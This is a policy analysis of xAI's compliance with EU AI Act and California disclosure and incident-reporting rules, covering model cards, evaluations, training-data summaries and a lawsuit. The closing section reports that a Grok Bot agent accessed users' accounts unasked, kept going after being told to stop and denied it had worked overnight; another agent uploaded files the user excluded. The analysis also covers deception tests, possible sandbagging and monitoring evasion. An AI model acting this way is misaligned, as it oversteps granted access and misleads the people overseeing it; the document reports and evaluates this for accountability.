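The Code also exempts a model from public summaries if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, called this a "pretty broad ranging clause". The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have gone through the full assessment and had its report submitted to the AI Office. Grok 4 came out a day before the Code, so xAI could argue that it qualifies as a reference model if it was available in Europe from the start.

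That probably wouldn't help with the newer models, because a similarly safe model can't score more than slightly higher than the reference on tests of general ability. On GDPval-AA, an independent test of office work that rates models on an Elo scale, Grok 4.5 scored 1535 and Grok 4.3 scored 1085. On the usual Elo formula, a gap of 450 points means that Grok 4.5 would win

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−450/400)) ≈ 93%

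of head-to-head comparisons with Grok 4.3, which is itself newer than Grok 4. Grok 4.6 isn't a close match for Grok 4.5 either. Its score on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a set of difficult command-line tasks, was 26.0%, compared with 15.7% for Grok 4.5.

### Do the cards cover the four risks?

Signatories to the Code must assess all four of its named risks for every model with systemic risk, and each assessment must include model evaluations. xAI therefore can't skip evaluating manipulation on the grounds that Grok 4.5 and 4.6 are mainly for coding and office work.

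| Risk | Grok 4.20 card (April) | Grok 4.5 card (July) | Grok 4.6 card (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Biology and chemistry tests | Five biology and chemistry suites, plus refusal tests | Seven biology and chemistry suites, plus refusal tests |
| Cyber offence | Hacking test | One ability test and one refusal test | Four ability tests and one refusal test |
| Loss of control | Audit for misbehaviour, plus a test for lying | Tests for lying and flattery | Tests for lying and flattery |
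| Harmful manipulation | Assessed in its own section | None | None |

**Manipulation.** The Code's definition of this risk covers targeting high-stakes decision-makers as well as large populations. The closest test in the Grok 4.5 card measures "epistemic bias", meaning whether the model favours one side of a contentious issue or gives opinions where it should be neutral. Grok 4.5 did so 20.4% of the time, which SpaceXAI described as "contained". The test doesn't measure how persuasive the model is or whether it deliberately tries to persuade someone over a long conversation. xAI dropped this test from the Grok 4.6 card.

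xAI plans to add Grok 4.5 and 4.6 to its consumer apps and to X. Once the models are on a social network, xAI would have a much weaker case for leaving out a manipulation test. Until then, it could argue that they have little opportunity to manipulate the public, because they launched as tools for developers and office workers. Under the Code, a material change in how a model is used is a reason to update its Model Report, and a model's reach can increase some risks. xAI can't simply use the April results for Grok 4.20 instead, because Grok 4.5 is a new model.

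The Code's definition of loss of control covers people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. The possible causes it lists include deception, a model resisting changes to its goals, and a model autonomously creating or improving AI systems. xAI has published results relevant to the last cause, but it presents them as evidence of the model's usefulness. On an internal benchmark of tasks that xAI's engineers do when developing models, Grok 4.6 scored 61.1%, ahead of Grok 4.5 at 57.1% and Anthropic's Opus 5 at 52.6%. The benchmark has only 29 tasks, so the four-point gain over Grok 4.5 amounts to about one task. The score itself matters more than the gain, because some of the tasks involve checking training runs for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its training signal. A company that uses Grok for this is relying on it to help supervise other models.

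It therefore matters whether the model reports its own work honestly. xAI tested this with FalseClaimBench, which checks whether a coding agent claims to have done work that it never did. Grok 4.5's reports were fully true 84% of the time, compared with 59% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. xAI put this result in the coding section of the Grok 4.5 card and left the test out of the Grok 4.6 card.

xAI could have combined these results into a partial assessment of loss of control. It would still have needed to test whether the model resists correction, hides its actions or behaves differently when it recognises a test. The automated audit of Grok 4.20 was closer to what the Code describes than anything in the two later cards.

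On cyber offence, the Code covers models that make large-scale, sophisticated attacks easier by finding vulnerabilities, writing exploits or running operations. The Grok 4.6 card is fairly strong on the first two, but it reports no score for carrying out an attack from start to finish. The HackerBench suite includes tasks that require the model to chain reconnaissance and exploitation, but xAI gives only refusal results from it. Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of harmful or dual-use requests and refused no benign ones. Its score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous cyber knowledge rose from 83.2% to 90.1%, which doesn't fit easily with xAI's claim that the gains were mainly defensive.

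xAI covers the risk from **CBRN weapons** better than any other, at least for biology and chemistry. For radiological and nuclear weapons, the two newer cards report only how often the model refuses.

### Did xAI test the models at full strength?

The Code requires evaluations that are at least state-of-the-art and bring out a model's full abilities. Companies must get at least as much out of the model as a relevant attacker could, for instance by adjusting its tools, its prompts and the computing power it uses to answer.

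xAI got some of this right. It ran its main cyber tests with its own coding agent, a realistic setup for someone misusing the model, and switched off the production safeguards. But it reports all of Grok 4.6's cyber, biology and chemistry results at the "high" effort setting, even though the model also has a stronger one, "xhigh". The card includes both settings for several engineering and coding tests:

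| Test | Grok 4.6, high | Grok 4.6, xhigh |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3.2 (coding) | 69.9% | 70.8% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (coding) | 65.9% | 67.0% |
| CADBench (3D design) | 87.8% | 88.4% |
| EEBench (circuit design) | 53.0% | 60.0% |

The difference is usually about one point, but on EEBench it is seven points. Nobody outside xAI can tell whether the extra effort would help more with troubleshooting a virus experiment or with exploiting a web application, but an attacker would have good reason to try it.

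It's also unclear what xAI means by testing "without production safeguards". It could have used a version of the model that it never trained to refuse, or the released version with the filters turned off. In the second case, the model might still refuse to answer some questions, which would make it look less capable than it is.

Grok 4.6's lower score on ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find the most important mistake in a laboratory protocol, needs an explanation. Grok 4.6 scored 79.6%, down from 87.0% for Grok 4.5, although it did better on most of the other biology tests and rose from 71.1% to 80.7% on practical laboratory questions. The drop could be noise, a side effect of training, or the model refusing or holding back. The Code specifically requires companies to minimise the risk that a model deliberately underperforms in a test. xAI doesn't comment on the drop in the card,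 but the sample transcripts in a Model Report might show the cause.

The Code requires a safety margin because of these uncertainties. The margin has to allow for improvements after testing, tests that understate the model's abilities, and safeguards that fail. Suppose xAI's limit on the Virology Capabilities Test were 70%. Grok 4.6's score of 67.4% would be under the limit, but a gain as large as the one on EEBench would raise it to 74.4%. Because xAI hasn't published its actual thresholds, readers can't tell whether its margin would cover a gain of that size.

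Grok 4.6 scores 90.0% on the multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge, which leaves little room to detect further gains. The Code's example evaluation methods include human uplift studies, which measure whether people do better at a dangerous task with a model's help. These studies are expensive and the Code doesn't require them. Neither of the two newer cards reports one, so xAI has to infer from question-and-answer scores how much Grok would help an attacker.

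Some of the published numbers are also hard to reproduce. xAI lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 73.7% on the CyberGym test in the July card and at 81.8% on the same test in the August card. xAI takes rivals' scores from the rivals' own documents. A newer figure may have become available, but xAI doesn't explain the change.

### What outside evaluators have tested

The Code's requirement for independent external evaluators applies to each risk separately, and so do its exceptions for similarly safe models and failed searches for evaluators. A company that uses an exception must justify it in the Model Report. After a failed search, it must also allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

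Evaluators need expertise in the risk, good information security and enough access, including to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time, which under the Code is at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. There were only 21 business days between the European launches of Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6. Evaluators could have started on an unfinished version, as they did with Grok 4.20, but xAI would have had to arrange this around the time it launched Grok 4.5.

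xAI gave its outside cyber evaluators an unrestricted version of Grok 4.6, which fits what the Code requires on access. The card doesn't mention the evaluators' qualifications or any outside evaluation of manipulation.

Scale AI's radiological and nuclear refusal test adds little because xAI doesn't give the number of questions. The 97.9% score could mean one failure in 47 questions or ten in 480.

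Independent tests of Grok's general abilities are much easier to find, and two are relevant to loss of control because they measure how well a model works unsupervised. In SWE-Marathon, run by the company Abundant AI, models attempt software projects that can take hours and millions of tokens. Grok 4.6 completed 31.9% of them, compared with 50.0% for Opus 5. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, run by Harbor, Grok 4.6 scored 26.0% and Opus 5 scored 43.5%. These results give xAI some support, since Grok 4.6 appears less capable of long autonomous work than the strongest model tested. But under the Code, a model is judged against its developer's own risk criteria, not against rivals, and these evaluators weren't testing whether Grok would misbehave.

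The SWE-Marathon results also show the risk of relying on a single setup. In the July card, Grok 4.5 came first with 29.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 26.0%. In the August card, which used a newer version of the benchmark and ran each rival model with its own company's agent software, Opus 4.8 scored 48.8% and Grok 4.5 scored 29.4%. The new benchmark version may account for much of the difference, but a model's measured ability can depend heavily on how evaluators run it.

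The Code does not count anyone as independent who has a financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory or its associates. That would rule out the coding company Cursor, which Musk's company had acquired, according to Axios. Cursor ran CursorBench, where Grok 4.6 came first.

After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, and publish the criteria for choosing them. This is one of the few duties in the chapter that outsiders can check directly. Neither the Grok 4.5 card nor the Grok 4.6 card includes or links to these criteria, though xAI could have published them elsewhere. In general, the company can't delay or block publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days after it learns of them, so the public could eventually learn more from their reports than from the cards.

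### What only the AI Office can check

xAI may have tested for manipulation and left the results out of its model cards, so the gaps in the cards don't prove that it skipped any assessments. The AI Office can check by reading the Model Reports. It also knows when the reports arrived, whether xAI asked for extra time, and how xAI justified any missing outside evaluations.

The office can also ask for a larger set of test transcripts and for records of xAI's key decisions on risk. For Grok 4.6, the most useful request would be for any manipulation and loss-of-control evaluations that xAI completed before 12 August, and any biology and cyber results at the "xhigh" setting. If xAI can't produce the manipulation and loss-of-control evaluations, it didn't complete the assessment that the Code requires before a model goes on the market.

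## Does xAI document its training data and copyright policy as required?

xAI discloses more about its training data than it did a year ago, largely because the EU and California now require it. Its EU summary for Grok 4.5 uses the Commission's template but leaves the most informative fields nearly empty. The update for Grok 4.6 is better, mainly on copyright, but X is the only website xAI names in it, and xAI names no public dataset in either version. In California, xAI met the first deadline under AB 2013, the state's law on training-data disclosure, with a page that covers nothing newer than Grok 4.1. It is also asking a federal appeals court to stop the state from enforcing that law against it.

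### The four duties in Article 53

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to xAI even though the company didn't sign the Code's Transparency and Copyright chapters. The article requires four documents, but only the training summary, which must be "sufficiently detailed", has to be public. xAI can keep its copyright policy private. The technical documentation for regulators must cover the model's architecture, training process, data, computing power and energy use.

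The Act requires model providers to give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the models' abilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act. xAI's cards cover intended uses and restrictions, but the Act also requires providers to give these customers other details, including the number of parameters and the type and origin of the training data. xAI may send customers a fuller document, but the public doesn't know whether it does.

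The European Commission published the template for the summary in July 2025 in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. Using the template is mandatory, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The Act's preamble explains that the summary should help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, for example by listing the main datasets. A useful test is therefore whether a newspaper publisher could learn from the summary that xAI had probably copied its articles.

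### Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 against the template

| Part of the template | July version (Grok 4.5) | August version (Grok 4.6) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, model and dates | Complete | Complete | Met |
| Data size, types and languages | Top size bracket for text, images, audio and video | Same, plus X posts and Cursor data | Met |
| Public datasets | None named | None named; general description added | Unmet |
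| Licensed and other private data | Licensed text and images; data from unnamed third parties | More detail on the kinds of data | Met |
| Crawled websites | Categories of site | Categories, plus X | Largely unmet |
| User data | Conversations with Grok | Same | Partly met |
| Synthetic data | "Grok" and internal models | Grok 4.3 and unnamed models, with purposes | Partly met |
| Other sources | One vague sentence | Adds employees and tutors | Met in August |
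| Copyright opt-outs | X users only | X users and instructions on websites | Partly met in August |
| Illegal content | Filters, keyword rules and classifiers | Same | Met |

The formal details are in order. The Act requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative there, and SpaceXAI names EDSR, of Tallinn. The July version is dated six days before the model reached the EU market, so it appears to have been on time. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, three months after OpenAI published that model's system card.

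xAI's answers are weakest where a copyright holder would look first. Where the template asks for a list of large public datasets, xAI writes that Grok 4.5's primary source is text, images, audio and video from the internet. It also ticked the box confirming that it had trained on public datasets, which would weaken any argument that it collected this material with its own crawler and used no large ready-made dataset.

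In its instructions, the Commission asks companies to list the top 10% of domain names they crawled, by volume of content scraped. In July, xAI gave only categories, such as patent databases and document-sharing platforms. In August, SpaceXAI wrote that the largest domains "may comprise" a mix of sources, including X, although the company can look up which domains they are. The publisher in the test above would learn nothing about its own site from either statement.

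xAI could argue that the names are trade secrets, which the Act's preamble says providers may protect. The template already allows for this, however. It lets a company tick a box for commercially licensed data without naming the licensor, and asks it to name other private datasets only if they are already publicly known. The Commission did not extend the same allowance to crawled domains.

In August, xAI disclosed that it had fine-tuned Grok 4.6 on anonymised data about how people work in the coding tool Cursor, but it put this in the general description of the text data instead of the section on user data, where it belongs. That section still mentions only conversations with Grok, so a Cursor user who read only that part would miss the disclosure. xAI also changed its stated source for some of its synthetic data from "internal models" in July to "other models" in August. The new wording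 could include models from other companies, although xAI may not have intended the change.

### Opt-outs and the copyright policy

EU copyright law generally allows companies to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rightsholder has reserved its rights. For material online, the reservation should be machine-readable, usually through robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers may not collect from a website. Article 53 requires a provider's copyright policy to cover identifying and respecting these reservations.

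xAI's July answer on this was two sentences long. It wrote that it respects opt-out signals, and gave the example of not training on posts by X users who have opted out. That is a setting in xAI's own product and does nothing for a newspaper whose site it crawls. In August it added that it respects instructions that crawled content should not be used to train its "generative foundation models".

The new sentence leaves three things unclear:

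- xAI doesn't name robots.txt or any other protocol, although the template asks which ones a provider honours.
- The wording could cover only instructions aimed at xAI's models, or any general ban on AI training.
- The template also asks about data bought from third parties, and xAI doesn't say whether those suppliers respected opt-outs.

Site owners also need a crawler's technical identifier to block it in robots.txt. xAI calls its crawler "xAI Web Crawler", which reads more like a description than an identifier.

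The August version contains one measure that resembles one in the Copyright chapter, which xAI refused to sign. Signatories of that chapter exclude websites that EU courts or authorities recognise as persistent, commercial-scale infringers. xAI uses a US list of notorious piracy markets, and only as "a signal" when deciding what to exclude. xAI would have to explain to the AI Office why this non-binding list is an adequate substitute.

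These answers are the main public evidence of what xAI's copyright policy contains. The additions came ten days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, and they suggest that xAI had a fuller policy by August than it described in July, or that it developed one in between.

### Models without a summary

xAI has published a summary for one other product, a voice model called Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0. In xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Voice* (2026), dated 29 July, the company lists no model that it depends on and puts the text data in a lower size bracket than Grok 4.5's. That suggests xAI trained it separately, which makes it less likely that the voice model counts as a frontier model under SB 53.

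xAI doesn't appear to have published summaries for Grok 4.3 or Grok 4.7. Grok 4.3 may still have the Act's extra time for older models. Grok 4.7, with its new base model, does not, so if xAI offers it in the EU without a summary, it is in breach.

xAI's disclosure under California's training-data law gives the date when each model began training. Grok 3, Grok 4, Grok 4 Fast and Grok Code Fast 1 all began in about September 2024, which suggests that they share a common base. Grok 4.1 began in about May 2025, which suggests that it had its own pre-training run. If so, it was a new model when it came out in November 2025 and needed a summary from its first day on the EU market. The evidence isn't conclusive, because "began training" could refer to a later stage, and models with the same start date could still have been trained separately.

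### AB 2013 and xAI's disclosure

AB 2013 is much broader than SB 53 because it has no compute or revenue threshold. It applies to generative AI systems released since 2022 that Californians can use, whether free or paid. Developers had to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets, covering twelve items, by 1 January 2026, and must do so again before each new release or substantial modification (FindLaw, 2025). The law's definition of training includes testing, validating and fine-tuning (ETO AGORA, *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*).

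xAI met the deadline by putting its disclosure at the end of the December framework, a safety document where few artists or writers would think to look.

| Item | xAI's answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Internet data, third parties, users, contractors, internal data | Partly met: no names |
| How the data serve the system's purpose | To build "maximally truth-seeking" models | Partly met: no link to particular data |
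| Number of data points | "trillions to tens of trillions of tokens" | Met |
| Types of data points | None given | Unmet |
| Copyright, trademark, patent or public domain | Public-domain data, and data xAI has "the necessary rights to use" | Partly met |
| Bought or licensed | Some datasets were | Met |
| Personal information | "may incidentally include" it | Partly met |
| Aggregate consumer information | "may incidentally include" it | Partly met |
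| Cleaning and processing, with purpose | To prepare data for the stages of training | Met |
| Collection period | Since March 2023, and ongoing | Met |
| Dates of first use | Training start date for each model | Met |
| Synthetic data | Used in several stages of training | Met |

The statute requires xAI to disclose whether its datasets include material protected by copyright, but xAI instead addresses whether it is allowed to use the datasets. A company that copied millions of books and relied on fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without permission, could give the same answer. xAI's claim that personal information is only incidental is also hard to accept, because it lists users among its sources.

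Vague answers may still satisfy the statute. It doesn't define "high-level", and California's attorney general had issued no guidance by January, according to Sokhansanj's *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026). OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is similarly general. Its description of public data, data from partners, and information from users and trainers doesn't identify any of the sources.

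More seriously, xAI's disclosure may be out of date. It ends with Grok 4.1 and lists no image or voice products, which AB 2013 covers even if they are too small for SB 53. Under AB 2013, retraining or fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification if it materially changes a system's performance, so xAI probably needed to update the disclosure for Grok 4.20 and every flagship since. On 30 November, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) still linked to the December document as xAI's California disclosure.

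xAI could argue that its EU summaries fill the gap for Grok 4.5 and 4.6, since they are also on its website. They cover most of the twelve items, and the types of data better than the December page does. They omit aggregate consumer information and the dates when xAI first used the data, and they don't say directly whether the data include copyrighted works.

### How much has disclosure improved?

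Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models grades AI developers on openness in its Foundation Model Transparency Index, awarding one point or none for each indicator. The *xAI Transparency Report*, part of the December 2025 edition, gives xAI zero on all twenty indicators about data. The graders relied on documents from the Grok 3 period and found no information for most of the twenty.

The August summary would probably earn a few of those points today. It describes how xAI acquires data and what it uses synthetic data for, and with some generosity it identifies the products that supply user data. Most of the other indicators would stay at zero:

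- Stanford wants the data size to one significant figure, such as 3 × 10^12 tokens, and xAI gives only "more than 10 trillion".
- It wants the share of each main language, and xAI mentions "strong English coverage".
- It wants the five largest sources of public and licensed data, which xAI doesn't name.

By this rough count, xAI has gone from zero to about three out of twenty. The index measures openness, not legal compliance, so a low score doesn't show a breach.

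### The lawsuit against AB 2013

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, the day before the date on its own disclosure. It argues that its choice of datasets is a trade secret and that forcing it to publish them takes its property without compensation, contrary to the Fifth Amendment. The datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", it wrote in the complaint, as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. xAI also argues that the law is too vague and that it compels speech, contrary to the First Amendment.

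The property claim depends on how much detail the law requires. California's lawyers argue that it requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. Sokhansanj adds that OpenAI and Anthropic posted disclosures without suing. In xAI's favour, he notes that the law also covers models released before the legislature passed it, when developers had more reason to expect secrecy. That helps xAI only with its oldest models, since California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024, about when Grok 3 began training.

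xAI's own conduct weakens the claim further. In its September reply brief, it argued that even a partial account of its sources could tip off competitors. Three weeks earlier, it had published the EU summary in which it disclosed using Cursor data, X posts and synthetic data from Grok 4.3. xAI could answer that it published those facts under legal compulsion too, but they are no longer secret.

The speech claim depends on which constitutional test applies. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which the state must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely tailored to it. Courts apply a more lenient test, intermediate scrutiny, to commercial speech, and an even more lenient one to required disclosures of purely factual, uncontroversial information. xAI argues that commercial speech is only speech that proposes a transaction, which a page about training data doesn't do. In a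 brief supporting the state, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) replies that courts developed that definition for speech that companies choose to make, and compares the disclosure to an ingredient label.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training-transparency law on 4 March 2026. He treated the disclosures as probably commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and found that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. He criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

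xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November. The judges seemed sceptical of xAI's position, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported, though one of them, Danielle Forrest, also pressed the state on where its power to demand information would end.

Nine days earlier, the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report their own greenhouse gas emissions but blocked a requirement to report those of their suppliers and customers, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Upholds California's Scope 1 and Scope 2 Emissions Reporting Requirements* (2026). The court reasoned that reports on suppliers and customers concerned the conduct of independent third parties and were not commercial speech. Most of AB 2013 covers xAI's own product, so it resembles the requirement the court allowed. xAI could best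 use the ruling to challenge the item on dataset owners, although that item covers material xAI collected or bought itself.

The Ninth Circuit had not published a decision by 28 November, and the district court case is on hold, so xAI must comply with AB 2013 for now. A win on appeal would free xAI from the law only while the case continues, and would not affect its EU duties. The reasoning behind such a ruling could also threaten SB 53. That law's exception for trade secrets protects it against much of the property claim, but the compelled speech argument would still apply.

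## Has xAI reported its incidents as the rules require?

No known Grok incident meets California's definition of a critical safety incident, so xAI has probably had nothing to report there. The EU's definition of a serious incident is wider, and it may well cover the sexualised images of real people that Grok produced in late 2025 and early 2026. If it does, and if the duty already applied to the model involved, xAI had to send the AI Office a first report within 15 days. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI sent one, because both laws keep incident reports confidential.

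### What counts as an incident

In SB 53, the California Legislature limited critical safety incidents to four kinds of event:

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or extracts them, and death or bodily injury results;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

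The first three categories apply only once harm has occurred. This limit was deliberate, since the California Assembly analysis records that amendments narrowed some categories to events that result in harm. The fourth can apply before anyone is hurt, but only when the model deceives its developer rather than a user. Developers must report incidents involving frontier models, while the law only encourages them to report those involving smaller models.

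The EU duty is in Article 55 of the AI Act, which the European Union (2024) published in its Official Journal. Providers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident by its outcome, and the law firm Latham & Watkins lists the possible outcomes as:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
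- infringement of obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Harm to one person can make an incident reportable in the EU, whereas California's second category covers only catastrophic risks. The fundamental-rights outcome matters most for xAI because it requires no injury, and a chatbot can violate someone's privacy or dignity much more easily than it can kill them.

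It's also the hardest outcome to apply. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents covers the Act's separate duty for high-risk AI systems, not the one in Article 55. The Commission published a reporting form for general-purpose models on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. xAI therefore knows what to put in a report but has less help deciding when it must file one.

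### Deadlines

The Act requires reporting "without undue delay" but sets no fixed deadline. The Safety and Security chapter, which xAI signed, does set one (*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025).

| Rule | Event | Deadline for first report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police |
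| SB 53 | Any critical safety incident | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Code | Death of a person | 10 days |
| Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

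California's reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, while the Code's runs from when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved.

The Code also requires a more detailed report than California does. California asks for the date of the incident, a short and plain statement of what happened, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Under the Code, the first report must also cover the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the evidence of the model's role, and the company's response. The company must update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. It must then send a final version within 60 days, with a root-cause analysis that covers the inputs, the outputs and any safeguards that failed.

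Filing in a borderline case should carry little legal risk. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm adds that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

### The prompt change of May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok's bot on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other subjects. xAI explained the next day that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. According to BNO News' *Unauthorized prompt change led to Grok’s controversial responses, xAI says* (2025), xAI made three promises:

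- to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code;
- to add reviews so that no single employee could change the bot's behaviour alone;
- to set up a team to monitor its answers around the clock.

xAI didn't owe anyone a report. The EU duty began on 2 August 2025, and California hadn't yet passed SB 53.

The same event probably wouldn't be reportable today either. California's first category covers tampering with a model's weights, and a system prompt is only text that the model reads before the user's message. Nobody was hurt, and the person who changed the prompt was apparently an insider with access to it. In the EU, a bot that changes the subject to a conspiracy theory doesn't obviously infringe any legal obligation, and BNO News noted that the bot didn't appear to take a side.

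The Code's "near miss" category fits better. It covers situations in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. One person was able to change what Grok told a mass audience, and a subtler edit might have lasted longer. A near miss doesn't need its own report, but the Future of Life Institute includes near misses among the events that can require a company to update its Model Report or reassess its framework.

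### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

On 8 July 2025, less than two months after those promises, Grok praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks in replies on X. xAI began deleting the posts that day and apologised on X on 12 July. It blamed an update to the code that supplied the bot with context, and said the underlying language model wasn't the cause. The update had made Grok echo extremist posts by X users and had been live for 16 hours, although xAI had promised round-the-clock monitoring.

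The EU duty took effect 25 days later, so xAI again had nothing to file. California would still not require a report under today's rules, because the posts caused no death, injury or property damage.

Whether EU rules required a report is a closer question. Antisemitic incitement threatens rights to dignity and non-discrimination, but the Act refers to infringements of *obligations* under EU law. EU rules against hate speech work largely through national criminal law and duties on platforms such as X. A regulator would need to identify a specific duty that someone had broken, and offensive speech isn't always illegal. xAI's explanation that the model wasn't the cause would be a weak defence, because the model wrote the posts and the Code covers incidents to which a model contributed "directly or indirectly".

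xAI's public statements on both 2025 incidents were fairly informative. They gave the approximate timing, the cause and the remedy, which is a good part of what a first report to the AI Office would contain. They didn't describe the harm or who was affected.

### The sexualised images

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give Grok a photo of a real person and ask it to undress them or put them in a sexual pose. Users generated and spread at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images this way, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that tracks such material, reported that people had used Grok to make sexual images of children who appeared to be 11 to 13, according to Soha's *Bê bối ảnh nóng chấn động châu Âu*, a Vietnamese article based on Reuters.

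X responded first, in early January, when its safety account wrote that it removes illegal content and permanently suspends offending accounts, and that people who prompt Grok to make such content would face the same consequences as people who post it. In mid-January, xAI changed Grok to stop accounts from editing photos of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, according to Bug's Croatian report *Europska unija pokrenula istragu zbog Grokovih seksualiziranih slika*. As reported, neither response explained why Grok's safeguards had allowed the images or how many Grok had made. xAI had disclosed more about the cause of both 2025 incidents.

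California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, partway through these events, but it doesn't cover them. Its list of catastrophic incidents doesn't include sexual imagery, however many victims there are. The list's category of crimes that a model commits without supervision wouldn't fit either, since people asked for the images. CalMatters (2025) reported that critics thought the law's definition of catastrophe was too narrow, though they mentioned disinformation, discrimination and environmental damage, not this kind of abuse.

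The EU definition could cover the images in two ways. First, altering a photo of an identifiable person uses their personal data, and EU data protection law is meant to protect a fundamental right, so making a sexual image without consent could breach the kind of obligation the definition covers. Second, the Code counts serious harm to mental health, which such images can cause. The Future of Life Institute overview lists non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material among the example risks for signatories to consider, so xAI would struggle to argue that the Code's drafters did not have such images in mind.

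xAI would still have several arguments against a duty to report.

The Code requires a report when a company suspects that its model caused an infringement, and this wording presupposes an infringement. In January 2026 no authority had found one, and the European Commission had only just opened an investigation into X. But a company that waited for a ruling would never meet a 15-day deadline, because investigations take much longer. The Commission's spokesman had also called the images illegal, according to Vesti.bg's *Разследват за педофилия изкуствения интелект на Мъск*.

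**xAI could argue that a different model made the images.** Article 55 covers only models with systemic risk, and xAI's image generator may not be one. xAI's card for Grok 4.20, a later model, describes image generation as a separate tool. If the same was true in January, a Grok language model would still have read the requests and passed them to the tool, and the Code covers that sort of indirect involvement. The argument would be much stronger if the requests had bypassed the language model.

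The reporting duty may not have started for Grok 4.1, xAI's flagship model at the time. If Grok 4.1 descends from Grok 4, xAI has until August 2027 to comply, but its later training date suggests that it was a new model without that extension.

The third argument is probably the strongest, because it depends on facts that only xAI has. Without it, the images look reportable. X had responded publicly by 8 January, and xAI owned X, so a first report would have been due by 23 January at the latest. The Commission couldn't enforce the duty until August, but the Code requires signatories to keep incident records for at least five years, so the evidence should exist until early 2031.

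### Grok's agents in 2026

Three later cases involve Grok products that write software or act on a user's behalf. In each one, outsiders found the problem before xAI made it public.

In July 2026 a researcher called Cereblab found that Grok Build was uploading users' entire code projects to storage that xAI controlled. Dawn.fi's Finnish article *Muskin tekoälyfirma keräsi itselleen käyttäjiensä ohjelmakoodit luvatta* (2026) reported that other coding tools sent only the files they needed to edit. According to Playtech's *Grok Build a încărcat codul complet al utilizatorilor în cloud*, a Romanian account of reporting by The Verge, the upload included a file that Cereblab had told the agent not to open and deleted passwords that remained in the project's history. Opting out of training didn't stop the uploads.

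xAI apologised on X and switched the feature off remotely, and Musk promised that the company would delete the data. Nobody independent has verified the deletion, and Musk didn't say how many projects the uploads had affected.

If the projects contained personal data, uploading them might have infringed EU data protection law. The AI Act fits this case poorly because the software around the model did the uploading. The Code's root-cause analysis is supposed to include the model outputs that led to the harm, and there may have been none here. The more relevant duty is probably the one in data protection law to notify authorities of breaches, generally within 72 hours.

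The case of Grok Bot, an agent that connects to a user's work accounts, comes closer to loss of control. UA.News' *Grok Bot AI agent sent 31 data access requests without user commands*, citing Ars Technica, reported that agents on two employees' laptops made 31 requests over five days for data in calendars, email, Slack and GitHub. Some came at night or while a laptop was shut. One employee told the agent four times to stop acting on its own. It replied that it would stop suggesting regular checks, and later made more requests. When the employee asked whether it had accessed the accounts, it said it hadn't worked overnight.

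NewCore, the security company that found the requests, contacted xAI's support staff on 4 November 2026. The staff said the agent was designed to look for tasks without being asked. Eight days later, a setting to turn this behaviour off appeared in Cursor's administration panel. The behaviour is on by default.

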